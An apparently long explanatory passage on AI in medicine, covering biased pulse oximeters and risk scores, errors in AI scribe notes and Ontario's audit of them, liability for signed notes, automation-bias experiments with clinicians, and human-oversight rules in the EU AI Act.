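A machine can also disadvantage some patients without casting doubt on what they say. A pulse oximeter, which clips to a finger and shines light through it to estimate blood oxygen, overstates the level more often in people with dark skin. In 2020 Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with direct measurements of arterial blood and found that the oximeters missed low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The FDA warned about the problem in 2021, and in January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test the devices on more people with a wider range of skin tones.

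A nurse misled by a false oximeter reading may still believe everything the patient tells her, whereas Kathryn's doctors discounted information they could have had from Kathryn. Both problems can occur together if a patient says he is short of breath and the nurse takes a normal reading as proof that he is merely anxious. An arterial blood test can show whether the patient or the nurse is right, and researchers used the same test to expose the oximeter's fault. No laboratory test could have shown whether Kathryn was honest, so it was more important for her doctors to let her explain.

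### Who answers for a wrong score

Kathryn had nobody obvious to appeal to. Her doctors could not change the score, and the company did not disclose how it had calculated it. Even a legal right to see her records would not by itself have got the score corrected.

Several people could still be asked to account for what happened. Whoever runs the database should answer for entries that attribute an animal's medicine to its owner. Bamboo Health should explain what its scores count, since nobody else can, and show what evidence it has that its flags are right. The hospital decided how its staff would use the scores. The doctors should explain why they did not ask Kathryn about the prescriptions before they stopped treating her. They couldn't have known how the program weighed the prescriptions, but a short conversation might have told them about the pets.

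Bamboo Health's statement that the score should not decide alone would help Kathryn in a complaint against a doctor who had refused her solely because of her score, since he would have ignored the maker's advice. The statement also protects the company by leaving the doctor in the moral crumple zone. He can be blamed for disregarding a warning if he prescribes and the patient overdoses, or for relying too much on the score if he refuses and the patient suffers. Meanwhile, the company withholds the information he would need to judge the score properly.

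But the two mistakes do not carry the same risk for the doctor. Suspicious prescribing can trigger an automatic alert and threaten his licence. Leaving a patient in pain triggers no alert, and the patient is a weak forum by Bovens's standard. A doctor who wanted only to avoid trouble would follow a high score even if he thought it was wrong. Better software would not change that unless somebody also reviewed refusals to prescribe.

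Patients may respond by saying less. A patient who expects to lose her treatment if she is honest about her drug use has a reason to hide it, and she might then hide a real addiction from the doctor who could treat it. *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning* (De Proost and Pozzi, 2024) argues that when patients distrust medical AI, people should ask whether the institutions using it deserve trust, rather than assume that the patients need correcting.

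Some philosophers look for a remedy in how people build and use these systems together. *Ubuntu as a complementary perspective for addressing epistemic (in)justice* (2023) notes that Pozzi calls the problem structural but does not describe the collective practices that would correct it. It recommends drawing on Ubuntu, an African tradition that understands people through their relationships with one another.

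Herzog and Branford (2025), in *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, also start from relationships. They see decision-support systems as standing between patients, staff and researchers, and affecting the knowledge these groups share. On their account, AI can exclude staff as well as patients from discussions of what a patient values, what good health means for her and how she lives with her disease. They want the aim of including these people to guide a system's design from the start. They also challenge the idea that doctors will soon have a duty to use AI because it is the state of the art.

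If designers had consulted people with chronic pain, they would probably have heard about long rural journeys and the need for several specialists before treating either as a sign of misuse. They might still not have thought of sick pets. To get mistakes like that corrected, a patient needs to see the entries behind her score and reach a named person with the power to change them. Until that person decides, her explanation could appear beside the number, so that the next doctor at least reads both.

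## AI scribes and the signature on the medical record

Kathryn's explanation about her pets could help her only if somebody wrote it down where the next doctor would see it. In many consultations, software called an AI scribe now listens to the conversation and drafts the clinical note. About 28% of Canadian physicians use one, according to Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). The doctor still signs the note, and the signature makes it the official account of the visit.

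### From speech to signed note

A typical scribe works like this:

1. A phone or computer records the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript.
3. A language model, a program that generates text, condenses the transcript into a draft note with the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan.
4. The doctor reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.
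5. The signed note goes into the EHR.

With early AI scribes, people at an outside company usually checked the draft before the doctor saw it. Newer versions skip this step, so the doctor is now the first person to read the note, according to Gerke and Simon (2025) in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*.

Most errors enter at the second and third steps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and collected hundreds of errors in *One note in three*. One product replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. The names sound alike, so the speech recognition was probably at fault. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible and the note gave it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said that an examination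 was impossible, but the note included a physical examination describing a rash.

Other errors come from drafting the note. One product left out a doctor's diagnosis of gastroenteritis but kept the advice that followed from it. It had worked from a written transcript, so speech recognition could not have caused the omission. In another case, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace, but two products recorded the splint as the treatment given.

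A person taking notes would probably have asked about the inaudible name. Jennifer Geetter, a lawyer who spoke to Healthcare Dive, points out that an AI scribe fills in unclear speech without flagging the doubt to the doctor.

### The Ontario audit

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), a report by Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, examines how the province chose its AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, approved 20 vendors, and from April 2025 doctors could buy from that list, though they were free to use other products. To test the software, the agency gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors sent back the notes their systems produced, and medical professionals from two provincial health bodies assessed them.

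- Nine of the 20 systems fabricated information. Some added referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and one note included the finding "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Every system made at least one of these kinds of error. Some accounts make the omissions look rarer than they were. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a meeting where Spence spoke, reports that 30% of systems produced incomplete notes, but that figure counts only the six that failed both times.

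Two consultations are too few to establish how often a scribe makes errors. One indistinct drug name might account for many of the 12 substitutions, since all the vendors had the same recordings. But the test also gave the vendors an advantage, because they produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result.

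The errors did little to hurt a vendor's chances. Supply Ontario scored vendors out of 530 points, of which 159 (30%) were for a presence in Ontario and 20 (4%) for accurate notes. A vendor needed 371 points in total but no minimum on any one criterion. A vendor that scored zero on accuracy and on every security and bias criterion would have lost 93 points and could still have reached 437. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

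That left much of the error-checking to doctors. OntarioMD, one of the bodies that assessed the notes, issued guidelines telling doctors to review each draft, but the software was not required to make them confirm that they had. Spence recommended adding that requirement. She had also noticed a scribe running at her own appointment and asked her doctor to check the transcript.

### The replies to the audit

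Supply Ontario refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. It argued that the scored criteria and the mandatory requirements at an earlier stage together gave them enough. This is a weak defence, because vendors passed the earlier stage by declaring that they met the requirements. The agency agreed to set minimum scores in future, but promised only to work with vendors on whether mandatory confirmation by doctors was feasible.

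Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, stressed that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors had come up in testing rather than in real use, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026). 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026) reports that he also said practitioners would always review the notes before making a decision. The errors did come up in testing, but that is little reassurance because the province approved the products after seeing them. The audit also did not look at notes from real visits, so it could not show that those were any better.

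Falk called the findings old news because the products dated from 2024 and "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". He was roughly right about the products' age, but Fox and colleagues found the same kinds of error in notes they collected in June and August 2026. Falk himself thought scribes probably still hallucinate.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes, argue in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that the most important finding was how far Supply Ontario had relied on the vendors' own claims. Only nine of the 20 vendors had supplied independent security reports, yet the province had assured doctors that approved scribes met its requirements for clinical functions, privacy and data storage. A doctor who believed this can fairly be excused for trusting the product in general, but not for signing a note without reading it.

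### How often scribes go wrong

Fox and colleagues produced the most detailed count of errors in AI scribes' notes. They used 142 consultations: 57 British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 American ones, and 40 they wrote themselves. Three scribes produced 565 notes, which AI models searched for possible errors. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each error, and a third settled disagreements. At least one error survived this check in 177 notes (31.3%).

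That percentage depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are about what counts as an error. When the team repeated the review on a fifth of the notes, 28% had an error by the original standard, but one of the models found errors in 97% of them when told to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. Two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but they also judged that all 13 of the rejected errors they saw were genuine. Their standard therefore seems closer to the more lenient one, unless they tended to accept anything already flagged.

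The scribes also worked without patient records, which in many hospitals would supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the figure from 31.3% to 24.8%. No real patients took part, and the team did not compare the notes with notes written by clinicians.

The University of California, Davis, tested a scribe on real visits. Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describes a pilot in July and August 2024, in which 31 physicians used one for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts:

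- Something the physician would have included was missing: 64 notes (18%)
- The scribe had made something up: 41 (11.5%)
- It had wrongly included or misattributed something from the conversation: 33 (9.3%)
- At least one error could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it: 19 (5.3%)

About two-thirds of the drafts had no problem. But if the 356 were typical, roughly 400 of the 7,545 contained a potentially serious error. The physicians were volunteers judging notes of their own visits, usually within a few hours. They could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so 18% is probably too low.

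The vendor also supplied data on physicians' edits to 960 of the notes, and physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. They may still have read all of those unedited notes before signing, because more than enough drafts were good to account for them. A record of edits is poor evidence of review because it looks the same whether a physician carefully reads a perfect draft or signs it without looking.

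Complaints from doctors are another source of evidence, though a patchy one. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors at UCSF had sent through the scribe's app. 470 physicians used the scribe in 50,123 visits, but only 55 sent written comments, and one of them wrote 151 of the 467. Of the 390 comments related to safety, 72 (18.5%) were about medicines, such as a wrong dose or a misspelled name. Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that problems exist and do not claim to measure how common they are. A doctor may correct a wrong dose in seconds and see no reason to report it, which keeps the patient safe but leaves the vendor unaware of the error.

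Doctors' own notes contain errors too. A vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standardised visits, blinded raters scored the human notes higher on every measure. Scribes therefore seem somewhat worse than people at writing notes, but the right comparison for a hospital is probably a tired doctor typing while the patient talks.

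### What doctors gain

The benefits are large enough to explain why doctors want scribes. Canada Health Infoway, a national digital health body, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a free one-year licence, and more than 10,000 registered within two weeks. An independent evaluation, reported by the C.D. Howe Institute, found that about 90% of the clinicians considered the tool valuable. About 80% said it significantly reduced their mental load, and a similar share felt more engaged with their patients.

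Roughly three-quarters of the clinicians in the evaluation said they saved time. About a fifth of those, or about 15% of all the clinicians, used it to see or take on more patients, and around half spent it on other clinical or administrative work. Crawford put the average saving for Ontario's doctors at about five hours a week. The evaluation relied on clinicians' own reports, so it doesn't show that patients were healthier. Still, a doctor who is less exhausted and can look at the patient may notice things she would have missed while typing. Some physicians at UCSF said the scribe prevented mistakes they made when they listened and took notes at the same time.

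The time saved also limits how much checking anyone can expect. For a doctor who sees 100 patients a week, five hours saved is three minutes per visit. Spending three more minutes checking each note would use up all the time saved.

### Why omissions survive review

A doctor can catch a fabrication, such as an examination she did not perform, by reading the draft note. To catch an omission, she has to remember the conversation well enough to notice what is missing. A draft that leaves out the patient's breathlessness can still be fluent and well organised, and by the end of a clinic she may have had 20 other conversations.

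The same difference appears when software checks the notes. Fox and colleagues report a companion study in which AI models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at detecting notes with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 at detecting notes with omissions. A more laborious method, listing every fact in the transcript and then checking the note for each one, worked better. Even so, one version caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission, and another caught 36.9% but raised more false alarms.

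Some false statements are also hard to spot. One patient said a pain had "started yesterday", and the note gave the exact date and a time of day. A reader might take such detail as a sign of care. Fox and colleagues advise doctors reviewing a note to concentrate on allergies and medicines, examinations, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave aloud, and plans that the note records as already carried out.

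They did not measure how many errors doctors catch before signing, and neither did the Ontario audit or the Davis pilot. The Texas Medical Liability Trust, a malpractice insurer, warns in the Healthcare Dive article that doctors may review notes less carefully as they come to rely on the software. Experiments with other kinds of machine output have tested how well clinicians notice errors.

Regulators nevertheless rely on clinicians' review. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, NHS England, which runs England's health service, issued guidance in April 2025 directing hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices. The British position seems to have changed since. Fox and colleagues write that by August 2026, a scribe that summarises a consultation did not count as a medical device in Great Britain if a clinician was to review the summary. This review is therefore both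 the main safeguard and the grounds for lighter regulation, although nobody has shown how well it works.

### How a signed error spreads

Once the doctor has signed the note, other people treat it as fact. The commentary *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) describes how an error can then spread. A later note may copy it, a referral letter may summarise it, staff may use it to assign billing codes, and other AI tools may take it as input. The next medication list may repeat a wrong dose, and if the note omits breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that the patient mentioned it.

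Copying is an old problem in electronic records. Fox and colleagues cite research finding that 54% to 78% of the text in hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. AI scribes add a new source of mistakes that can be copied into later notes, and the repetition makes a mistake look better supported than it is.

In one of the census's consultations, a patient with chest pain answered inaudibly when the clinician asked about allergies, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. If a doctor had signed the note, a referral letter might have repeated the allergy, and the hospital might have entered it in its own record. A doctor treating the patient for a suspected heart attack would then have found the allergy in three places, all based on the same unclear audio, and might have withheld aspirin, an important early treatment.

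Correcting a note may not correct other documents that repeat its error. If the first doctor amends her note a week later, the referral letter keeps the error unless somebody remembers to send a new one. Sorin and Klang want researchers to trace errors from the visit through later notes, orders and AI summaries, and to record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. They cite no study that has done this for scribes.

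### Recordings and what patients say

The recording could settle many disputes about a note, but it is also a privacy risk. In September 2024, an unapproved transcription tool recorded staff discussing patients in a meeting at an Ontario hospital, then automatically sent its notes to current and former employees. Voices are also harder to anonymize than text. Gerke and Simon describe the option of destroying the recording and keeping only a transcript with the identifying details removed. If nobody has checked the transcript properly by then, the physician can correct it only from memory.

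Losing the recording matters even more after an injury. Suppose a patient says she told her doctor about chest pain, but the signed note does not mention it. If the recording exists, a court or review committee can check whether she did and the scribe left it out. Without it, they have only her word against a note signed by a professional, and they may well discount hers. Investigators of the first Therac-25 overdose had a similar difficulty because the machine's printout was off. The software company may benefit from the loss, since the best evidence that its product caused the error is gone.

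A hospital could keep recordings for a limited time, perhaps a few months, with strict rules on who may listen. That would give patients time to read the note and object. Gerke and Simon recommend online portals where patients can see their notes and learn how to have them corrected, but warn hospitals against making patients feel responsible for catching errors.

Recording can also affect what patients are willing to say. Gerke and Simon describe a hypothetical patient, XY, who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms but does not want the answer recorded. XY refuses the scribe on the consent form. At the appointment, an assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor says he relies on the technology and asks whether there is "something specific" XY is worried about. XY gives in and, when the doctor later asks if there is anything else,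 says no instead of asking about the drugs.

The note of that visit could be accurate and still lack the fact the doctor most needed. Reviewing the draft would not reveal the omission, because XY never mentioned it.

No one knows how often this happens. Gerke and Simon acknowledge that some patients may talk more freely to a doctor who is no longer typing. But patients can face pressure to agree to a scribe. A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting described a physician who declined to see a patient because the patient had asked not to have one. Gerke and Simon think US informed consent law probably doesn't require doctors to disclose that they use a scribe, although wiretapping laws may require consent to the recording.

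### The liability sink

When a signed note contains an error that harms a patient, the doctor is the easiest person to sue. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the doctor to a heat sink, the part of a machine that draws off unwanted heat. A liability sink is a clinician who bears the legal consequences of a machine's errors because he or she signed off on its output. The idea extends Elish's moral crumple zone, which is mainly about blame, to legal liability.

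Lawton and colleagues wrote about software that recommends treatments, and their reasons come from the law of England and Wales:

- To win against the manufacturer, the patient has to identify and prove a defect in software that few people can inspect. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence.
- Software supplied without hardware does not appear to count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the main law on defective products.
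- The hospital usually pays for an employee's negligence, but the court must first find that the employee was at fault.
- The doctor can try to recover part of the cost from the software company, which may have excluded this in its contract.

Most of these reasons also apply to scribes. KevinMD's *AI in clinical documentation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in the United States, in which the vendor disclaims responsibility, the health system deploys the tool and the clinician signs. Federal Medicare rules require the person responsible for a patient's care to review and sign entries in the record, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *Malpractice Risks Associated with AI Generated Clinical Notes*.

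The article adds that a malpractice claim requires the scribe to make a significant error, the physician to fail to correct it, the resulting note to fall below the accepted standard of care, and the error to harm the patient. Doctors are therefore not liable for every slip, but a harmed patient may get no compensation. If the doctor reviewed the note as carefully as the law expects and still missed an omission, the claim against her fails, and the patient would have to attempt a difficult claim against the vendor.

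There is still a good case for holding the signer liable. She was in the room and, unlike anyone at the software company, knows what she and the patient said. She can correct a wrong dose in a few seconds, and she would have less reason to look for errors if someone else always paid for them. She also benefits from the time the scribe saves. Paul Forman, a family doctor in Markham, Ontario, who thinks highly of scribes, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that "responsibility ultimately still rests with the physician".

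This argument works better for scribes than for the software that Lawton and colleagues had in mind. A doctor who gets a recommendation to start insulin may have no way of knowing that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups. But if she reads in a scribe's note that she examined a patient during a telephone call, she knows it is false. She has both control and knowledge, so it seems fair to hold her accountable for signing the note.

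She has much less of either when a draft leaves something out, particularly if the product does so regularly. One scribe in the census omitted the doctor's diagnosis in 22 consultations, probably because of how it formatted its notes. The vendor could fix that once for every customer. Otherwise, each doctor has to notice the omission in every note. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, an article on moral responsibility, argues that when clinicians bear the liability, software companies have no incentive to make their products work better than profit requires. It also argues that this arrangement can harm clinicians even though their employers usually pay, because a lawsuit can damage them personally and professionally.

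Buyers also have some responsibility. Supply Ontario knew from its own tests that most of the approved products had recorded the wrong drug, while a doctor choosing from the list had only the province's assurance. Lawton and colleagues mention a proposal for clinicians and software companies to pool the risk through insurance, but the purchasing agency would also have to be accountable for what it knew about these errors.

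Spence's proposal that doctors confirm their review would make it easier to establish who had read what, but on its own it might mostly strengthen the case against the doctor. A doctor who has to tick a box after each of 25 visits a day will probably soon do it from habit, as the doctors at UCSF did with their alerts, and the tick would then be evidence against her if a note was wrong. The box would be more useful if the software also showed each drug, dose and allergy next to the words in the transcript it came from, and marked any words it had not recognized clearly. She could then check specific details, although she would still have to remember whatever the draft had left out.

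## Experiments on whether clinicians catch a machine's errors

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch errors when a machine reads a scan, suggests a diagnosis, or drafts a note as an AI scribe. AHRQ, the United States agency for research on health care quality, warns that people do not always review AI output effectively or consistently. It is hard to blame a clinician for missing an error that most clinicians would have missed.

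Researchers have tested whether clinicians catch a machine's errors by giving clinicians bad advice. Most have found automation bias, which Wachter also saw in the San Francisco nurse's trust in the barcode scan. Aviation researchers described the bias first, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and others later found it among clinicians using decision support.

### Wrong ratings on mammograms

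Radiologists rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 means nothing suspicious and 5 means cancer is very likely. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

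| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes any benefit from correct ones, and nobody rated mammograms without a suggestion to separate the two. If an inexperienced radiologist would have got 60% right without a suggestion, a correct one added about 20 percentage points and a wrong one took away about 40. A wrong rating may also make no difference to the patient, since ratings of 1 and 2 both mean that the radiologist sees no sign of cancer.

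The share of suggestions that were wrong, 30%, was also very high. Radiologists who saw that many errors in daily work would presumably stop trusting the software. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each might be harder to catch because radiologists would have had longer to learn that the software is usually right.

Later experiments suggest that experience gives more protection than Dratsch and colleagues found. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without software that sometimes raised false alarms. On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and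 without it. In a 2026 simulation with radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, wrong estimates cut the share of correct decisions about what to do next from 84.0% to 67.3%, but advanced residents' performance stayed about the same.

If this pattern is general, the people hospitals most hope a machine will help, such as junior doctors reading scans at night, are also the most likely to follow it when it is wrong.

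### Biased predictions and explanations

One proposed remedy is to show clinicians why the machine gave its answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this remedy with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The team included Wiens, who also worked on the second Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model, and Sjoding, who also worked on the study of pulse oximeters.

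The clinicians read accounts of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. They judged two cases alone, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time when they worked alone.

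| Help from the model | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 |

When the model's predictions were biased, explanations brought a small improvement that could easily be due to chance. Malcom and Smith describe one of the biases in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The model gave a high estimate of the likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model. In these patients it highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

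The heatmap showed that the model was using bones to diagnose lung conditions, and a clinician who understood this could have rejected the prediction at once. But *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know a model could be biased in this way, so they could not recognize the heatmap as a warning.

The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons. AI raised their accuracy in reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a similar visual explanation raised it only to 88.5%, a difference too small to rule out chance. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

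Without explanations, Jabbour's biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If the same effects held in a hospital, clinicians would still do better on average as long as fewer than about one prediction in five was biased (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20%). But with the pneumonia model, diagnoses would become slightly more accurate for most patients and much less accurate for people over 80. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model's mistakes fall on the same kinds of patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas one radiologist's mistakes are scattered.

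### Faulty advice from language models

Doctors now also consult language models, which explain their answers in fluent prose. An early trial, published in 2024, suggested that doctors trusted them too little. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with access to a language model and some without. Those with access scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that may be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, so the physicians who could use it must have missed or rejected much of its sound advice.

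Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether physicians trained to use language models would still be misled by their errors. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. They intended these errors to be detectable by a trained doctor, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

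Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, which suggests a larger drop among those who read the faulty advice.

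The trial had no group without AI, so it could not show whether bad advice was worse than none. A simulation with 223 health professionals did make that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct advice helped them greatly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI advice. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and a rating supplied by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (confidence interval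 1.4 to 13.9).

This is more promising than the heatmaps, perhaps because a red light shows a doctor where to look without requiring her to understand the model. But the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no reason to expect other models to make the same ones. Real errors may be harder for the traffic light to detect, since models trained on similar material may make the same mistakes. A green light would then mislead the doctor, as the barcode scan misled the nurse.

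### The MASAI trial

All of these experiments used artificial cases or unusual numbers of errors. The most important evidence from real care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Most mammograms then went to one radiologist, and those with the highest scores went to two.

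Hanhart and Zohar summarise the trial's latest results, which cover more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and cleared healthy women just as reliably. Interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next, were no more common with AI. They are a good test of what screening missed. A health service deciding how to screen women should give this trial far more weight than the experiment with 27 radiologists and a simulated machine.

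But MASAI measured how well the whole arrangement worked, and did not test how often radiologists corrected the software when it was wrong. A team can find more cancers overall and still miss more of those that the machine misses. The following figures are hypothetical, although the totals are close to those in the trial:

| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the software marks | 64 | 76 |
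| 20 that the software misses | 10 | 4 |
| All 100 | 74 | 80 |

The radiologists find 12 more of the cancers that the software marks. They find six fewer of the others, because a clean result reassures them and only one of them reads a mammogram with a low score. The service should still use the software, since radiologists find six more cancers in all with it. But they miss cancers in six women that they would have found under the old arrangement. If one of these women complains, a review could easily conclude that the radiologist was careless, when the radiologist was working in a system that found more cancers partly by giving less attention to mammograms the software had not marked.

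Other evidence suggests that clinicians do not simply follow machines. Hanhart and Zohar cite research in which dermatologists took a decision aid's advice more readily when it was right than when it was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments into their notes. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It does not show that the doctors caught the chatbot's errors, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly wrote what the doctors would have written anyway.

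### What human review adds

Before a hospital relies on review, it needs to know how often the machine is wrong and what share of those errors reviewers catch. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of them are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. Reviewers would then miss 20 of the 50 errors.

- Wrong outputs: 50
- Errors that reviewers catch: 30
- Errors that remain: 20, or 2% of all outputs

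Whether a 2% error rate is good depends on how often clinicians would be wrong without the machine. If their unaided error rate is 4%, adding the machine halves it. If it is 1%, adding the machine doubles it, and the review looks worthwhile only because the hospital is comparing it with the machine alone.

Reviewers can also overrule a machine that is right. In this example, if they wrongly changed more than about 3% of the 950 correct outputs, they would add more errors than they removed. Medical Economics describes an essay in JAMA arguing that where AI alone consistently does better than people alone, it also tends to do better than the two together, so supervision by a doctor could make care worse. In the 2024 trial, physicians with a language model did worse than the model alone, which fits this argument. But the trial used written case summaries, so somebody had already examined the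 patient and decided what mattered.

### How staff work with algorithms

The anthropologist Roanne van Voorst observed and interviewed staff at two hospitals in the Netherlands and two in Estonia. *Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) describes a Dutch dermatologist who used a program that estimates from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. He knew it seldom missed a cancer but often raised false alarms. When it gave a very high score, he studied the picture again and asked to see the patient before doing anything else. A cardiologist said she and her "digital colleague" negotiated until they reached a sound decision.

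van Voorst calls this "collaborative tinkering" and regards the doctor and the program as a single hybrid decision-maker. She argues that the usual picture of human oversight, in which a machine produces an answer and an independent person then checks it, does not describe how these doctors work.

The dermatologist's sensible habit protects patients mainly from false alarms. He said his work began when the program raised an alarm, so he may not have looked as hard at a mole with a low score. His colleagues could not explain how they knew when to doubt a result. One told van Voorst, "You just know." Such intuition may be reliable, but it would do little to explain to a tribunal why a doctor dismissed a correct warning. The tribunal could not question a hybrid decision-maker, so it would still have to ask the doctor what she saw and did.

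At one Estonian laboratory, a program searched blood data for patterns linked to rare diseases. The staff told van Voorst that a human should always oversee it, but she saw nobody check its results. When she asked the department head whether it ever made a mistake, the head replied, "This algorithm makes no mistakes!" None of the staff she met knew how it worked. A drug company had paid for the program and asked that it detect diseases for which the company had, or was developing, treatments. The staff seemed to have forgotten this or never known it.

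van Voorst could attend only one short meeting there, and she does not claim that the program was wrong. She also admits that the comparison with the Dutch doctors is unfair, because the laboratory staff rarely saw patients. They could not have done the program's work themselves, so they had nothing to compare its answers with.

Lebovitz and colleagues' study of three radiology departments, discussed by Hanhart and Zohar, suggests that the means of checking also mattered in an American-style teaching hospital. Radiologists in only one department seriously questioned the software when it disagreed with them. They were reading chest CT scans and could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and look at earlier scans. Radiologists who had a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check the answer against, and their department was one of the two where staff either accepted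 the software's output or ignored it.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical ones. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

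Article 26 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the systems. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it poses a risk.

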